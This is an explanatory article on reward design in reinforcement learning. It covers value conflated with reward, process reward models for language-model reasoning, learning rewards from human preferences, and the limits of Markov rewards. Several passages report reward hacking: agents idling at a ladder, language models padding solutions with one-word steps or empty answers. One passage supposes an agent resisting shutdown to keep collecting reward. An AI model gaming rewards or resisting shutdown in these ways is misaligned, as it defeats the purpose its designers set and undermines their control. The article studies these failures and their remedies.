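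This threshold shrinks towards zero as M grows and ε shrinks, which is essentially Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues. If r̂ always conflates reward and value to at least some minimum degree β\*, however small, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that is best under r̂ has a true average of −1. Their proof shows that M > 9/β\*² and ε < β\*/3 are sufficient. For β\* = 0.1, that means an M above 900, but these bounds are generous, since β = 0.1 already produces this result with M = 20 in the table.

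### Why the change is sudden

The table shows no intermediate stage. A designer would see perfect behaviour at β = 0.05 and the worst possible behaviour at β = 0.07. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a picture.

In the long run, each policy spends some fraction of its time in each state. The three fractions add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle that has one corner for each state. A policy that always stays in the common state lies at that state's corner, and a policy that spreads its time evenly would lie in the middle. But the agent can't reach most of the triangle. Because it takes so long to leave the common state, no policy can spend more than about 1 percent of its time at the terminal goal. The points it can reach form a much flatter triangle along the bottom edge, with these corners:

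- staying in the common state
- staying at the instrumental goal
- going round, which means 98 percent of the time in the common state and just under 1 percent at each goal

A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's fraction multiplied by its reward. In the picture, a reward function is therefore a direction, and the best policy is the reachable point furthest in that direction. That point is always a corner, except when two corners tie.

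Since M is large, the true reward r points almost straight up, towards the terminal goal, and the best corner is the one for going round. The edge from that corner to the corner for staying at the instrumental goal is nearly level, so a reward at right angles to it, for which the two corners tie, also points almost straight up. Mixing in some of V* tilts the reward towards the instrumental goal. A slight tilt is enough to take it past the right angle, and the best corner is then the one for staying.

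### Ends that are hard to revisit

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the example that they expect to cause trouble elsewhere. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

The building with the hall, the key room and the chest shows how much the first property matters. In the endless version, the agent gets the chest's reward of 10 every third step. Suppose it can also linger in the key room for a reward of 1 per step, well below the average of 3.67 for going round. If we mix value into the rewards, lingering becomes the best policy only when β exceeds 8/9. Going round remains the best policy even with a badly conflated reward function because the agent can return to the chest so quickly.

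In some video games, rewarding a means can keep an agent from reaching the end. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues describe, agents played Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. Such functions often assign reward where people anticipate it, because of how people make choices. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. The agent can collect the reward for finishing only once, because the game then ends. But it can keep collecting reward at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stood there indefinitely.

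In *Private Eye*, the agent was supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect. Instead, it moved left and right below the window, collecting learned reward but no points. It sometimes jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues take these misses as a sign that the learned reward function also rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they count as a separate fault.

They add two hypothetical cases with more at stake. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer periods. An AI therapist whose reward function was learned from professional transcripts might receive reward for each short abstention. A cured patient leaves, which ends the reward, so the best policy could be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never move on to longer ones. A well-meaning provider would notice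 and correct this, but the system might then start repeating another intermediate step.

In the other case, the designers want the agent to shut down, so steps towards shutdown have instrumental value. If r̂ gives some reward for those steps, the agent may do best by staying on and repeating them. It would then resist shutdown to keep collecting that reward, whereas the usual worry is that an agent resists shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

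These cases resemble the three-state example, but the theorem applies only to that example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings. Its three adjustable numbers (c, k and β) have to match only three rewards in the example, but they would have to match a thousand in an environment with a thousand states. A learned reward function is unlikely to be such an exact mixture, so nobody can say what β was for the agent on the ladder. The theorem shows that slight conflation can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

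### Scores for steps of reasoning

Developers of large language models face the same choice between rewarding ends and rewarding means. A model can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning in written steps. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers treat the problem and the steps so far as the state, and the next step as the action. The obvious reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward comes only at the end and doesn't show which steps helped, so many developers also use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step.

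Some of these scores estimate whether a step is correct, based on the judgements of people who marked sample solutions. Human marking is expensive, so other developers let a language model complete each partial solution several times and record how often it gets the right answer. This frequency estimates the chance of eventual success, which is the value of the partial solution rather than its reward.

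Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem when it starts, and then writes these steps:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chooses a good method | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a doubtful substitution | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gets the right answer | 1 | +0.4 |

If the developers add up the chances as though they were rewards, the solution earns 2.9. Restating the problem ten more times would add another 5, which is more than the right answer could earn. The sum counts the same final reward again at every step, as it did with the values of the three rooms.

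Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a language model learns to exploit this. They scored a step as good if any of eight attempts to complete the solution from there succeeded. This is generous, because a step from which a single attempt succeeds a quarter of the time would count as good about 90 percent of the time. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to maximize the sum of these scores plus 5 for a correct answer.

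The model's solutions grew longer and its steps shorter. One solution began with general steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were each a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any positive score makes another step worth writing. The solution's total return was 146.42, of which a correct answer could have contributed at most 5.

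Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces anything above zero with zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain any. The other remedy uses the differences between neighbouring scores. When we add these up, the scores in the middle cancel, as they do in the proof of the shaping theorem. The solution then earns only the score of its first step plus the reward for success, so adding more steps doesn't increase the total. The model can still gain a little by writing a first step that scores well, so this isn't quite potential-based shaping.

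The table shows the share of problems that each version of the model solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always wrote its most likely continuation:

| Reward used in training | Problems solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Success only | 30.58 |
| Success and summed scores | 11.16 |
| Success and clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Success and differences | 30.68 |
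| Success, with both remedies | 31.44 |

After the first of five passes through the data, the summed scores had left the model less than half as accurate as it was before training, and its performance then declined further. The remedies prevented this collapse but improved on the plain success reward by less than one percentage point. Gao and colleagues also tried giving the model a learned estimate of correctness only once, at the end of the solution, so that it couldn't collect the reward repeatedly. The model scored 30.57 percent, almost the same as with the success reward alone.

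### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the score for a step should be the change in the chance of success, shown in the last column of the table above. In reinforcement learning, this change is the step's advantage under whichever policy completes the solution. Restating the problem scores zero, however often the model does it. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final result minus the chance at the start, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the example. The model can't influence the chance at the start, so it can increase the sum only by getting the right answer.

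They also explain why the distinction matters when a system searches among partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by value may keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because each step's value partly reflects how promising the position already was.

The chance of success depends on which policy completes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call that policy the prover and find that it should differ from the model being trained. If the model is its own prover, the added scores produce the same update as rewarding success alone, because standard training methods already compute the model's own advantages. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad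 ones. The best prover is between these extremes and can be weaker than the model it helps train. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover even for a model with 9 billion.

Adding these scores to the reward for success made training five to six times more data-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6 percent, compared with training on outcomes alone. So rewarding steps along the way can help considerably if the scores measure progress.

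When Setlur and colleagues used the prover's values in place of its advantages, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can still solve the problem after a pointless step, so that step gets a high value, and the model learns to repeat it before it has tried anything better. Subtracting the value of the previous state removes this undeserved credit. In theory, values and advantages should have led to the same updates. They differ by an amount that is the same for every action in a given state, so a learner that had scores for every possible next step would rank those steps identically with either measure, but a real learner has scores only for the steps it writes. Summing over many steps can't explain the repeated phrase, because the training rule credits each step with its own score and with eventual success, but not with the scores of later steps.

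A scorer that rates each step only on correctness can cause similar problems. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their scorer on human judgements of correctness, so its scores did not estimate value. But a correct step is still a means to a correct answer, and when they trained a model to maximise the sum of the scores, training collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Steps that only planned or discussed the problem scored well, while attempts to solve it risked mistakes, so the model learned to think about the problem without solving it.

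They replaced the sum of later scores with the lowest of them, so ten steps that each score 0.9 are worth no more than three such steps. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. It also reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent as many training steps.

Taking the minimum score means that extra steps no longer increase the reward, but it doesn't reward the model for finishing. At around step 270, the model began to produce empty answers or phrases such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The scorer reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings didn't take into account that nothing followed. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. The version with summed scores also collapsed at step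 25, despite having the same share of its answers checked.

Another of their attempts failed in the opposite way to padding. They compared each solution with the average score per step of other solutions. This turned out to penalise solutions with many steps, so the model learned to write everything as one enormous step.

### Practice in 2026

Developers still use step scores, and recent publications differ on how far to trust them. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding that summing the scores is a primary cause of the problem and describes taking the minimum as a substantial improvement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports models that earned near-perfect step scores in training while their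 true accuracy stagnated.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It suggests using partial credit, such as the fraction of valid steps so far, as a potential, and concludes that step scores are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This is true only if developers reward the change in partial credit at each step and set the potential to zero at the end of the solution. The guarantee doesn't cover a reward function that adds up the scores themselves, which is how Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues produced their failures.

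To limit this kind of exploitation, *rePIRL* (2026) averages the scores instead of summing them when it trains its reward model. An average doesn't grow with every extra step, but padding can still raise it if the padding scores better than the rest of the solution. Gao and colleagues tested artificial solutions that repeated their last sentence many times, and some still had higher length-adjusted scores than the original.

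Gao, Setlur, Cheng and their colleagues ran their reinforcement learning experiments on language models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A more capable scorer might score an emoji as worthless. But even a more accurate estimate of the chance of success would still be a value, and adding up accurate values counts the same success many times.

### When rewarding a means helps

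The theorem about conflation compares the policies that are best under r and under r̂, so it assumes an agent that finds the best policy. An agent with little time to learn may never find it, and can do better with a reward function that treats some means as ends.

Suppose a chest lies behind ten pairs of doors. In each pair, one door leads on and the other ends the trip. If only the chest gives a reward, an agent that guesses at random reaches it on one trip in 1,024, so an agent that lives for 100 trips has about a 9 percent chance of finding it. Now suppose that every correct door also gives a small reward, and that the agent repeats any choice that has brought reward. It then makes one wrong guess per pair on average and reaches the chest after about 11 trips. The doors are only means to the chest, but an agent rewarded for passing them collects far more from the chest over its lifetime.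 Because it can pass each door only once per trip, it can't keep collecting the same reward within a trip the way the boat did with its targets.

Potential-based shaping could supply these rewards without changing the best policy. Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge of useful steps into the agent's initial value estimates would also work. Both methods preserve the true ends, but they require a designer who knows those steps in advance.

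Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied evolved reward functions in 2009. According to Marklund and colleagues, the study found that these functions often reward instrumental goals as well as terminal ones, because this speeds up learning. Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals seem to have inborn desires for food and play, which are only indirectly related to genetic fitness. An animal rewarded only for having descendants would have almost nothing to learn from during its lifetime.

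Whether a reward function confuses means with ends therefore depends on whose ends we have in mind. If r represents reproductive success, a desire for food as an end confuses it with a means. But if r represents what the animal itself wants, food is one of its ends, and the animal has no reason to give it up when eating no longer helps it reproduce. Similarly, if a designer rewards an agent for opening doors, the designer wants them open for the sake of the chest, but the agent still has a reason to open them after someone empties the chest.

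## Can people's choices be read so that ends are separated from means?

Suppose an AI assistant learns what Alice likes from her choices, and she picks vegetables over ice cream. Marklund and colleagues offer two explanations. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

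Alice's choice of vegetables over ice cream fits two explanations. In the first, vegetables have a reward of 3 for her and ice cream has a reward of 1, with no later effects. In the second, vegetables have a reward of −1 but lead to a later reward of 4 from better health, while ice cream has a reward of 2 but leads to a later reward of −1. Under both explanations, the total is 3 for vegetables and 1 for ice cream.

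An agent's actions don't settle which things it values as ends and which as means, because shaping can move value between reward and continuation value without changing behaviour. People can also judge recordings of behaviour, which show outcomes as well as actions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) suggest in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that such judgements may make it easier to separate what a person wants from what she believes.

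### From choices to rewards

In the usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which she prefers. Researchers call the clips partial trajectories or segments. They assume that the person gives each clip a score and chooses between them with this probability:

P(first clip) = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

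Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A clip that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 percent chance. To learn a reward function, a computer adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

The result depends on what researchers assume the score to be. There are three main candidates:

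- Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- Cumulative advantage is the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip. It is 0 if every action was the best available, and negative otherwise.
- Bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards before the final state plus the value of the final state.

Marklund and Van Roy compare them on a grid where a robot should reach a treasure quickly. A smaller version has seven squares in a row. The treasure is on square 7 and has a reward of 10, every other square has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The robot starts on square 2. In clip A it takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

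One viewer knows the row has a wall at each end. Another wrongly believes the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving square 1 on the left would arrive at the treasure. Both want the same thing, but the first viewer gives square 1 a value of 4 and the second gives it a value of 9.

| Score | Clip A (left) | Clip B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either viewer | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, first viewer | −2 | 0 |
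| Cumulative advantage, second viewer | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return, first viewer | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, second viewer | 8 | 5 |

Partial return ranks A above B for both viewers because A is shorter. That seems wrong for the first viewer, who can see that B brings the robot closer to the treasure. The other two scores rank B higher for her and A higher for the viewer who believes in wrapping.

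Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return give the same lead here because both clips start on the same square. When no chance is involved, cumulative advantage is bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, so the two scores can rank clips differently when the clips start in different places. Luck can also make the scores differ. If someone buys a bad lottery ticket and wins, the bootstrapped return is high, but the cumulative advantage is negative because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

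Now suppose an agent that knows about the walls learns from the second viewer. If it assumes that she scores clips by cumulative advantage, it can explain why she thinks walking into the left wall is the best action on square 1 only by inferring a large reward for doing so. If it assumes that she scores them by bootstrapped return, it can give square 1 a high value while keeping the square's reward at −1. It can then discard her values and use her rewards, along with its own knowledge of the grid, to plan a route to the treasure.

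### How value becomes reward

Most reward learning has assumed that people choose by partial return. Suppose they choose by bootstrapped return instead, and the first viewer compares a step from square 2 to square 3 with a step from square 2 to square 1. Square 3 has a value of 6 and square 1 has a value of 4, so she chooses the step to square 3 with a probability of 88 percent.

A reward function fitted by partial return has to reproduce that 88 percent. If the fitted score includes the reward of the square where the robot arrives, the reward of square 2 appears in both scores and cancels. The fitted reward of square 3 therefore has to exceed that of square 1 by 2, although both true rewards are −1. Comparing steps from the other squares links the whole row in the same way, so the fitted rewards equal the first viewer's values, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, plus some constant.

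Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. Suppose that every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that a chain of comparisons connects all the states. With unlimited data, the fitted reward function r̂ then equals the person's value function V plus a constant. The proof has two parts:

- Using V as the reward function reproduces every choice probability exactly, so no other function can fit better.
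- The logistic formula gives a different probability for every difference in score, so any function that fits equally well must have the same differences between states as V.

More data would not help, and neither would a better-informed person, since the theorem holds for whatever values people have in mind.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. The fitted rewards there are the values themselves, which is conflation with β = 1, so the agent again stays at the instrumental goal forever. Theorem 3 says that this happens whenever

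M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

where M is the reward for the terminal goal and ε is the chance per step of leaving the common state. For ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. The theorem assumes that the person's values are exactly right, so the harm doesn't come from any mistake of hers.

Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the fit produces a mixture of reward and value. Using longer clips may not prevent the problem, because even slightly conflating the two can be disastrous in this example.

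### What people's choices look like

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested how people compare clips from a delivery game they built on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination scored 50, hitting a sheep scored −50, and either event ended the game. Each move normally scored −1, or −2 on brick. Some squares held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock worth −1.

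The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants first learned the rules by playing, with rewards described as dollars. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

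The game had no chance events, so the scores differ only in their weights on the value of the starting state, the rewards in the clip, and the value of the final state. Knox and colleagues measured how well each set of weights predicted preferences it hadn't been fitted to, with a lower loss meaning a better prediction.

| Score | Start value | Rewards | End value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | – | – | – | 0.693 |
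| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Cumulative advantage | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Best-fitting weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

People gave the final state almost as much weight as the rewards, so partial return describes their choices poorly. Bootstrapped return would have a weight of 0 on the starting state and 1 on both the rewards and the final state. Cumulative advantage differs only in its starting-state weight, which would be −1. The best-fitting weight for the starting state was −0.53, about halfway between the two, so people seem to have only partly taken into account how good the robot's starting position was.

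Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the preferences. With the full data, both partial return and cumulative advantage led to nearly optimal deliveries. With less data, cumulative advantage did so more often than partial return. With every amount of data, cumulative advantage also did at least as well as a version of bootstrapped return that used the true optimal values.

However, the full data included pairs that the researchers had added to help partial return. Without those pairs, on a scale where random moves score 0 and perfect play scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 and cumulative advantage scored 0.999. In each original pair, both clips had the same number of moves before the game ended, so adding a constant to the reward for every move didn't change any predicted choice, but it could change whether reaching the destination was worthwhile. The added pairs included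 clips that ended early, with a reward of 0 for the remaining steps, which showed that extra moves were penalized.

The study is good evidence that people look ahead, but weaker evidence about which score would work best with people who misunderstand the situation, because the participants had learned the rules and the researchers had removed those who seemed not to understand them.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

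Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why fitting by partial return has worked so often, even if people choose partly by advantage. When people choose by cumulative advantage and the learned reward is allowed to depend on the action, a partial-return fit learns the advantage of each action. Using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

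In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the advantage of staying at the instrumental goal is about −1.19 and the advantage of moving on is 0. An agent rewarded with advantages therefore moves on, while one rewarded with values stays. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so an agent rewarded with advantages cannot collect reward by lingering in a good state.

Learned advantages are never exact, and the errors can mislead an agent that uses them as rewards. If the advantages around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent gets the most reward by circling forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, it gets the most reward by ending the episode, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action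 with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the highest loop total and whether the optimal policy ended the episode.

They found that the learned numbers came closer to the correct maximum of 0 when the data included clips that continued, with no reward, after the episode ended. But they warn that the learned function often still has an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode. They recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage instead of adding up advantages as rewards.

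That recommendation removes the loops, but it doesn't separate means from ends, because an advantage already includes the person's view of what an action leads to. The second viewer's advantages, for example, would still send the robot into the left wall.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove from two axioms that choices between clips can reveal a person's goals even if her beliefs are wrong. They call this result the Alignment Theorem.

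The first is that a reward function can express what the person wants in the long run. Between any two lotteries over endless courses of events, she prefers the one with the higher average reward per step. If the averages are equal, she prefers the one that gains more reward along the way.

The second axiom connects her choices between clips to these preferences. She imagines events continuing after each clip under a fixed policy and fixed transition probabilities, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the endless course of events she imagines following it. Her imagined policy and probabilities may be wrong, but under them, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on where events start.

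The theorem has two conclusions:

- Some reward function r and value function V together reproduce all her choices by bootstrapped return.
- Whenever a pair r and V does this, r expresses what she wants in the long run.

The second conclusion is the important one because it means that no part of V can end up in r. When two clips end in the same state, whatever value the person gives that state appears in both scores and cancels, so her choice depends only on the rewards. In the row of squares, for example, a robot can go from square 2 to square 4 directly, for a partial return of −2, or go to square 1 first, for −4. Both viewers prefer the direct route by 2, although they disagree about the value of square 1.

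Long clips then determine the size of each reward. Suppose the best state has a reward of 10 and the worst has 0. A person compares a long stay in a third state with a long random mixture of the best and the worst. If she starts to prefer the mixture once the best state makes up more than 10 percent of it, the third state has a reward of 1. Her beliefs about the future can affect the learned rewards only by adding the same constant to all of them, which doesn't matter in an endless process.

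Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the grid wrapped around. The simulated people chose between short random clips according to the logistic formula. The learning system recovered the same reward function from both, with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 choices. That is a lot of choices for 25 squares, and about eight times as many as Knox and colleagues had from their 50 participants.

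The researchers had made learning harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended on the same square. Learning was faster when they used only pairs that ended on the same square. The improvement was especially large when they had multiplied the simulated person's values by up to 8, which otherwise slowed learning considerably. For Alice, the equivalent would be a choice between vegetables and an ice cream that she believes is just as healthy. If she chooses the ice cream, she had been eating vegetables for her health.

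### When the separation fails

The Alignment Theorem requires people to choose by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when people choose in one way and the learning system assumes another. The table shows whether the learned reward function matches the person's goals, given unlimited suitable data:

| How the person chooses | Fit by partial return | Fit by cumulative advantage | Fit by bootstrapped return |
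|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | If her beliefs are correct | If her beliefs are correct | If her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The middle row also assumes that the learning system knows the true transition probabilities. Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, but a system that uses it can't recover the goals of someone who chooses by advantage and has false beliefs. Participants in the delivery game were about halfway between the middle and bottom rows.

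Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model with an extra term for the starting state, which would cover such people. But if the learning system has to work out that term from the same choices, it may be unable to tell some reward functions apart. Suppose the hall, the key room and the chest in the building have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, with no discounting. A clip that starts at the chest and continues to the end has a bootstrapped return of 10. If the rewards were 0, 11 and 0, its return would be 0, so the clip helps to distinguish the two reward functions. With a free term for the starting state, the system could make up for the missing 10 under the second reward function by adding 10 to every clip that starts at the chest. With similar adjustments to the final values, both reward functions would fit every clip that can occur in the building.

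The theorem avoids this kind of ambiguity partly by assuming that people can compare any sequences of states, including impossible ones, such as jumping straight from the chest back to the key room. It is unclear how reliably people could judge such sequences, or the very long ones that the proof uses.

The learning system and the person must also use the same states to describe the world. Van Roy points out that people may keep track of different things than the system does. For example, Alice may enjoy vegetables only if she didn't eat them yesterday, while her assistant records only today's meal. Then no reward function over the assistant's states can express what she wants. The assistant would have to learn how she describes her situation as well as which situations she likes.

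A third difficulty is that people learn from what they watch. In the theorem, the second viewer's beliefs about how the grid works are fixed. But if a clip showed the robot bumping into the left wall and staying on square 1, she would probably stop believing that the row wraps around, and her values would change during the experiment. Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling people as uncertain about the world and letting each clip change their beliefs.

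### Recent methods and language models

Later work has tried to change the questions people are asked, the people answering them, or the score they are assumed to use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences between whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state. This largely avoids the dispute about scores, because the values of the starting and final states cancel, but it also makes it harder to tell which steps a preference was about.

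*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to choose in the way a learning method assumes. If people could learn to judge clips by partial return alone, the simplest method would be correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead collects people's reasons along with their choices. This could help with Alice, who might say that she is thinking of her health, but the method still scores each clip by its total reward, with no separate term for value.

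*SP3O* (2026) reports that most work on learning from preferences still assumes partial return. It proposes a score between partial return and cumulative advantage that includes the value of the last state and action. This score is close to bootstrapped return but assumes that people understand how the world responds to the policy they are judging.

Common methods for training language models on human preferences don't separate means from ends. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. In MDP terms, the conversation so far is the state, and each reply is a single action. If people judge a reply both by how good it is now and by where it will lead the conversation, the learned score contains both. Each comparison is between single actions taken from the same state, so the data can't show how much of the score is reward and how much is value.

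This does little harm if the system uses the score only to choose its next reply. Knox and colleagues note that the training of ChatGPT and similar systems treated each reply as a separate task, as though γ were 0. That would be hard to justify if the scores were rewards, since later turns matter too. If the scores are advantages, choosing the reply with the highest score is correct, because an advantage already includes the effects on later turns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports a 2024 result that the main method of training language models on preferences can be derived from either assumption, so the method's success isn't evidence of which is true.

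The distinction starts to matter when developers add up scores over a whole conversation. Suppose people prefer replies that ask a clarifying question because they expect a better answer to follow. A system that treats this preference as a reward may earn more by asking one question after another than by answering. Even a system that optimizes only its next reply learns from people's mistaken expectations, so it learns to ask a question that they wrongly expect to help.

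## Which ends can a reward function not express?

However well a system learns a reward function from people's choices, it can learn only ends that a reward function can express. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that this is not a limitation. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives at each step.

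The hypothesis is easy to satisfy when an end prescribes a definite action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward function can make any single policy of this kind the best one. It can give 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other. But few ends prescribe everything an agent does. Most allow several ways of acting, or rank some failures above others, and reward functions cannot always express such ends.

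### Acting differently in two states

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether, for any set of policies a designer considers acceptable, some reward function gives every policy in the set a higher value than every policy outside it. They considered only Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier, and proved that for some sets no such reward function exists.

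Suppose a cook serves lunch, then dinner, then lunch again, and so on forever. At each meal she makes fish or pasta, and the next meal comes round whatever she makes. She doesn't mind which dish she serves when, as long as lunch and dinner differ. With γ = 0.9 and lunch first, all the lunches together have a weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or 5.26, and all the dinners have a weight of 0.9 × 5.26, or 4.74. Her four policies have these values:

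| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Pasta | Yes | 5.26 R(lunch, fish) + 4.74 R(dinner, pasta) |
| Pasta | Fish | Yes | 5.26 R(lunch, pasta) + 4.74 R(dinner, fish) |
| Fish | Fish | No | 5.26 R(lunch, fish) + 4.74 R(dinner, fish) |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | 5.26 R(lunch, pasta) + 4.74 R(dinner, pasta) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, because each pair of policies includes each dish once at each meal. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. So no reward function can express the cook's aim. The proof works for any γ, and also when the order of meals is random, as long as her choices don't affect which meal comes next.

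A similar aim is easier to express. If the cook wants to serve fish at least once a day, a reward of −1 for each pasta dish gives values of 0 for fish twice, −4.74 and −5.26 for fish once, and −10 for pasta twice. The three acceptable policies have higher values than the fourth. But she can't make their three values equal, because the same sum would then make the fourth equal to them too.

Abel and colleagues show that a reward function also cannot express the aim of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. To test how common such aims are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set differed more from one another. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward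 function in a reasonable time if one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none.

### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues consider a person's preferences over courses of events and over lotteries between them. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The discount factor in the theorem can depend on what has just happened. A version of the proof exists in the proof-checking language Lean.

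| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of C into A and B doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
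| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting an event in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. |

The first four come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each course of events h has a utility u(h), and that the person ranks lotteries by their average utility. The fifth axiom turns utility into a sum of rewards. Compare a future h with an empty future, in which nothing more happens and utility is 0. If an event t comes first, the gap between the two becomes u(t, then h) − u(t), and the axiom says that this equals γ(t)·u(h). Writing r(t) for u(t) gives

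u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

This is the Bellman equation for one course of events. Anyone who divides value into present reward and continuation value therefore accepts the fifth axiom. The present reward is what an event would be worth if nothing followed it.

Completeness excludes ends that a person can't compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the examples of happiness and justice, and of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between a career in law and one in music would prefer law if the salary rose slightly, but many people who can't choose between the two would still be undecided.

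In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that the terminal goal of living things also violates the completeness axiom. They take this goal to be persistence, and note that evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, neither of which is better than the other. This seems to show less than they suggest, because the axiom concerns one agent's preferences over possible outcomes. A grasshopper could rank all its own possible futures even though nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

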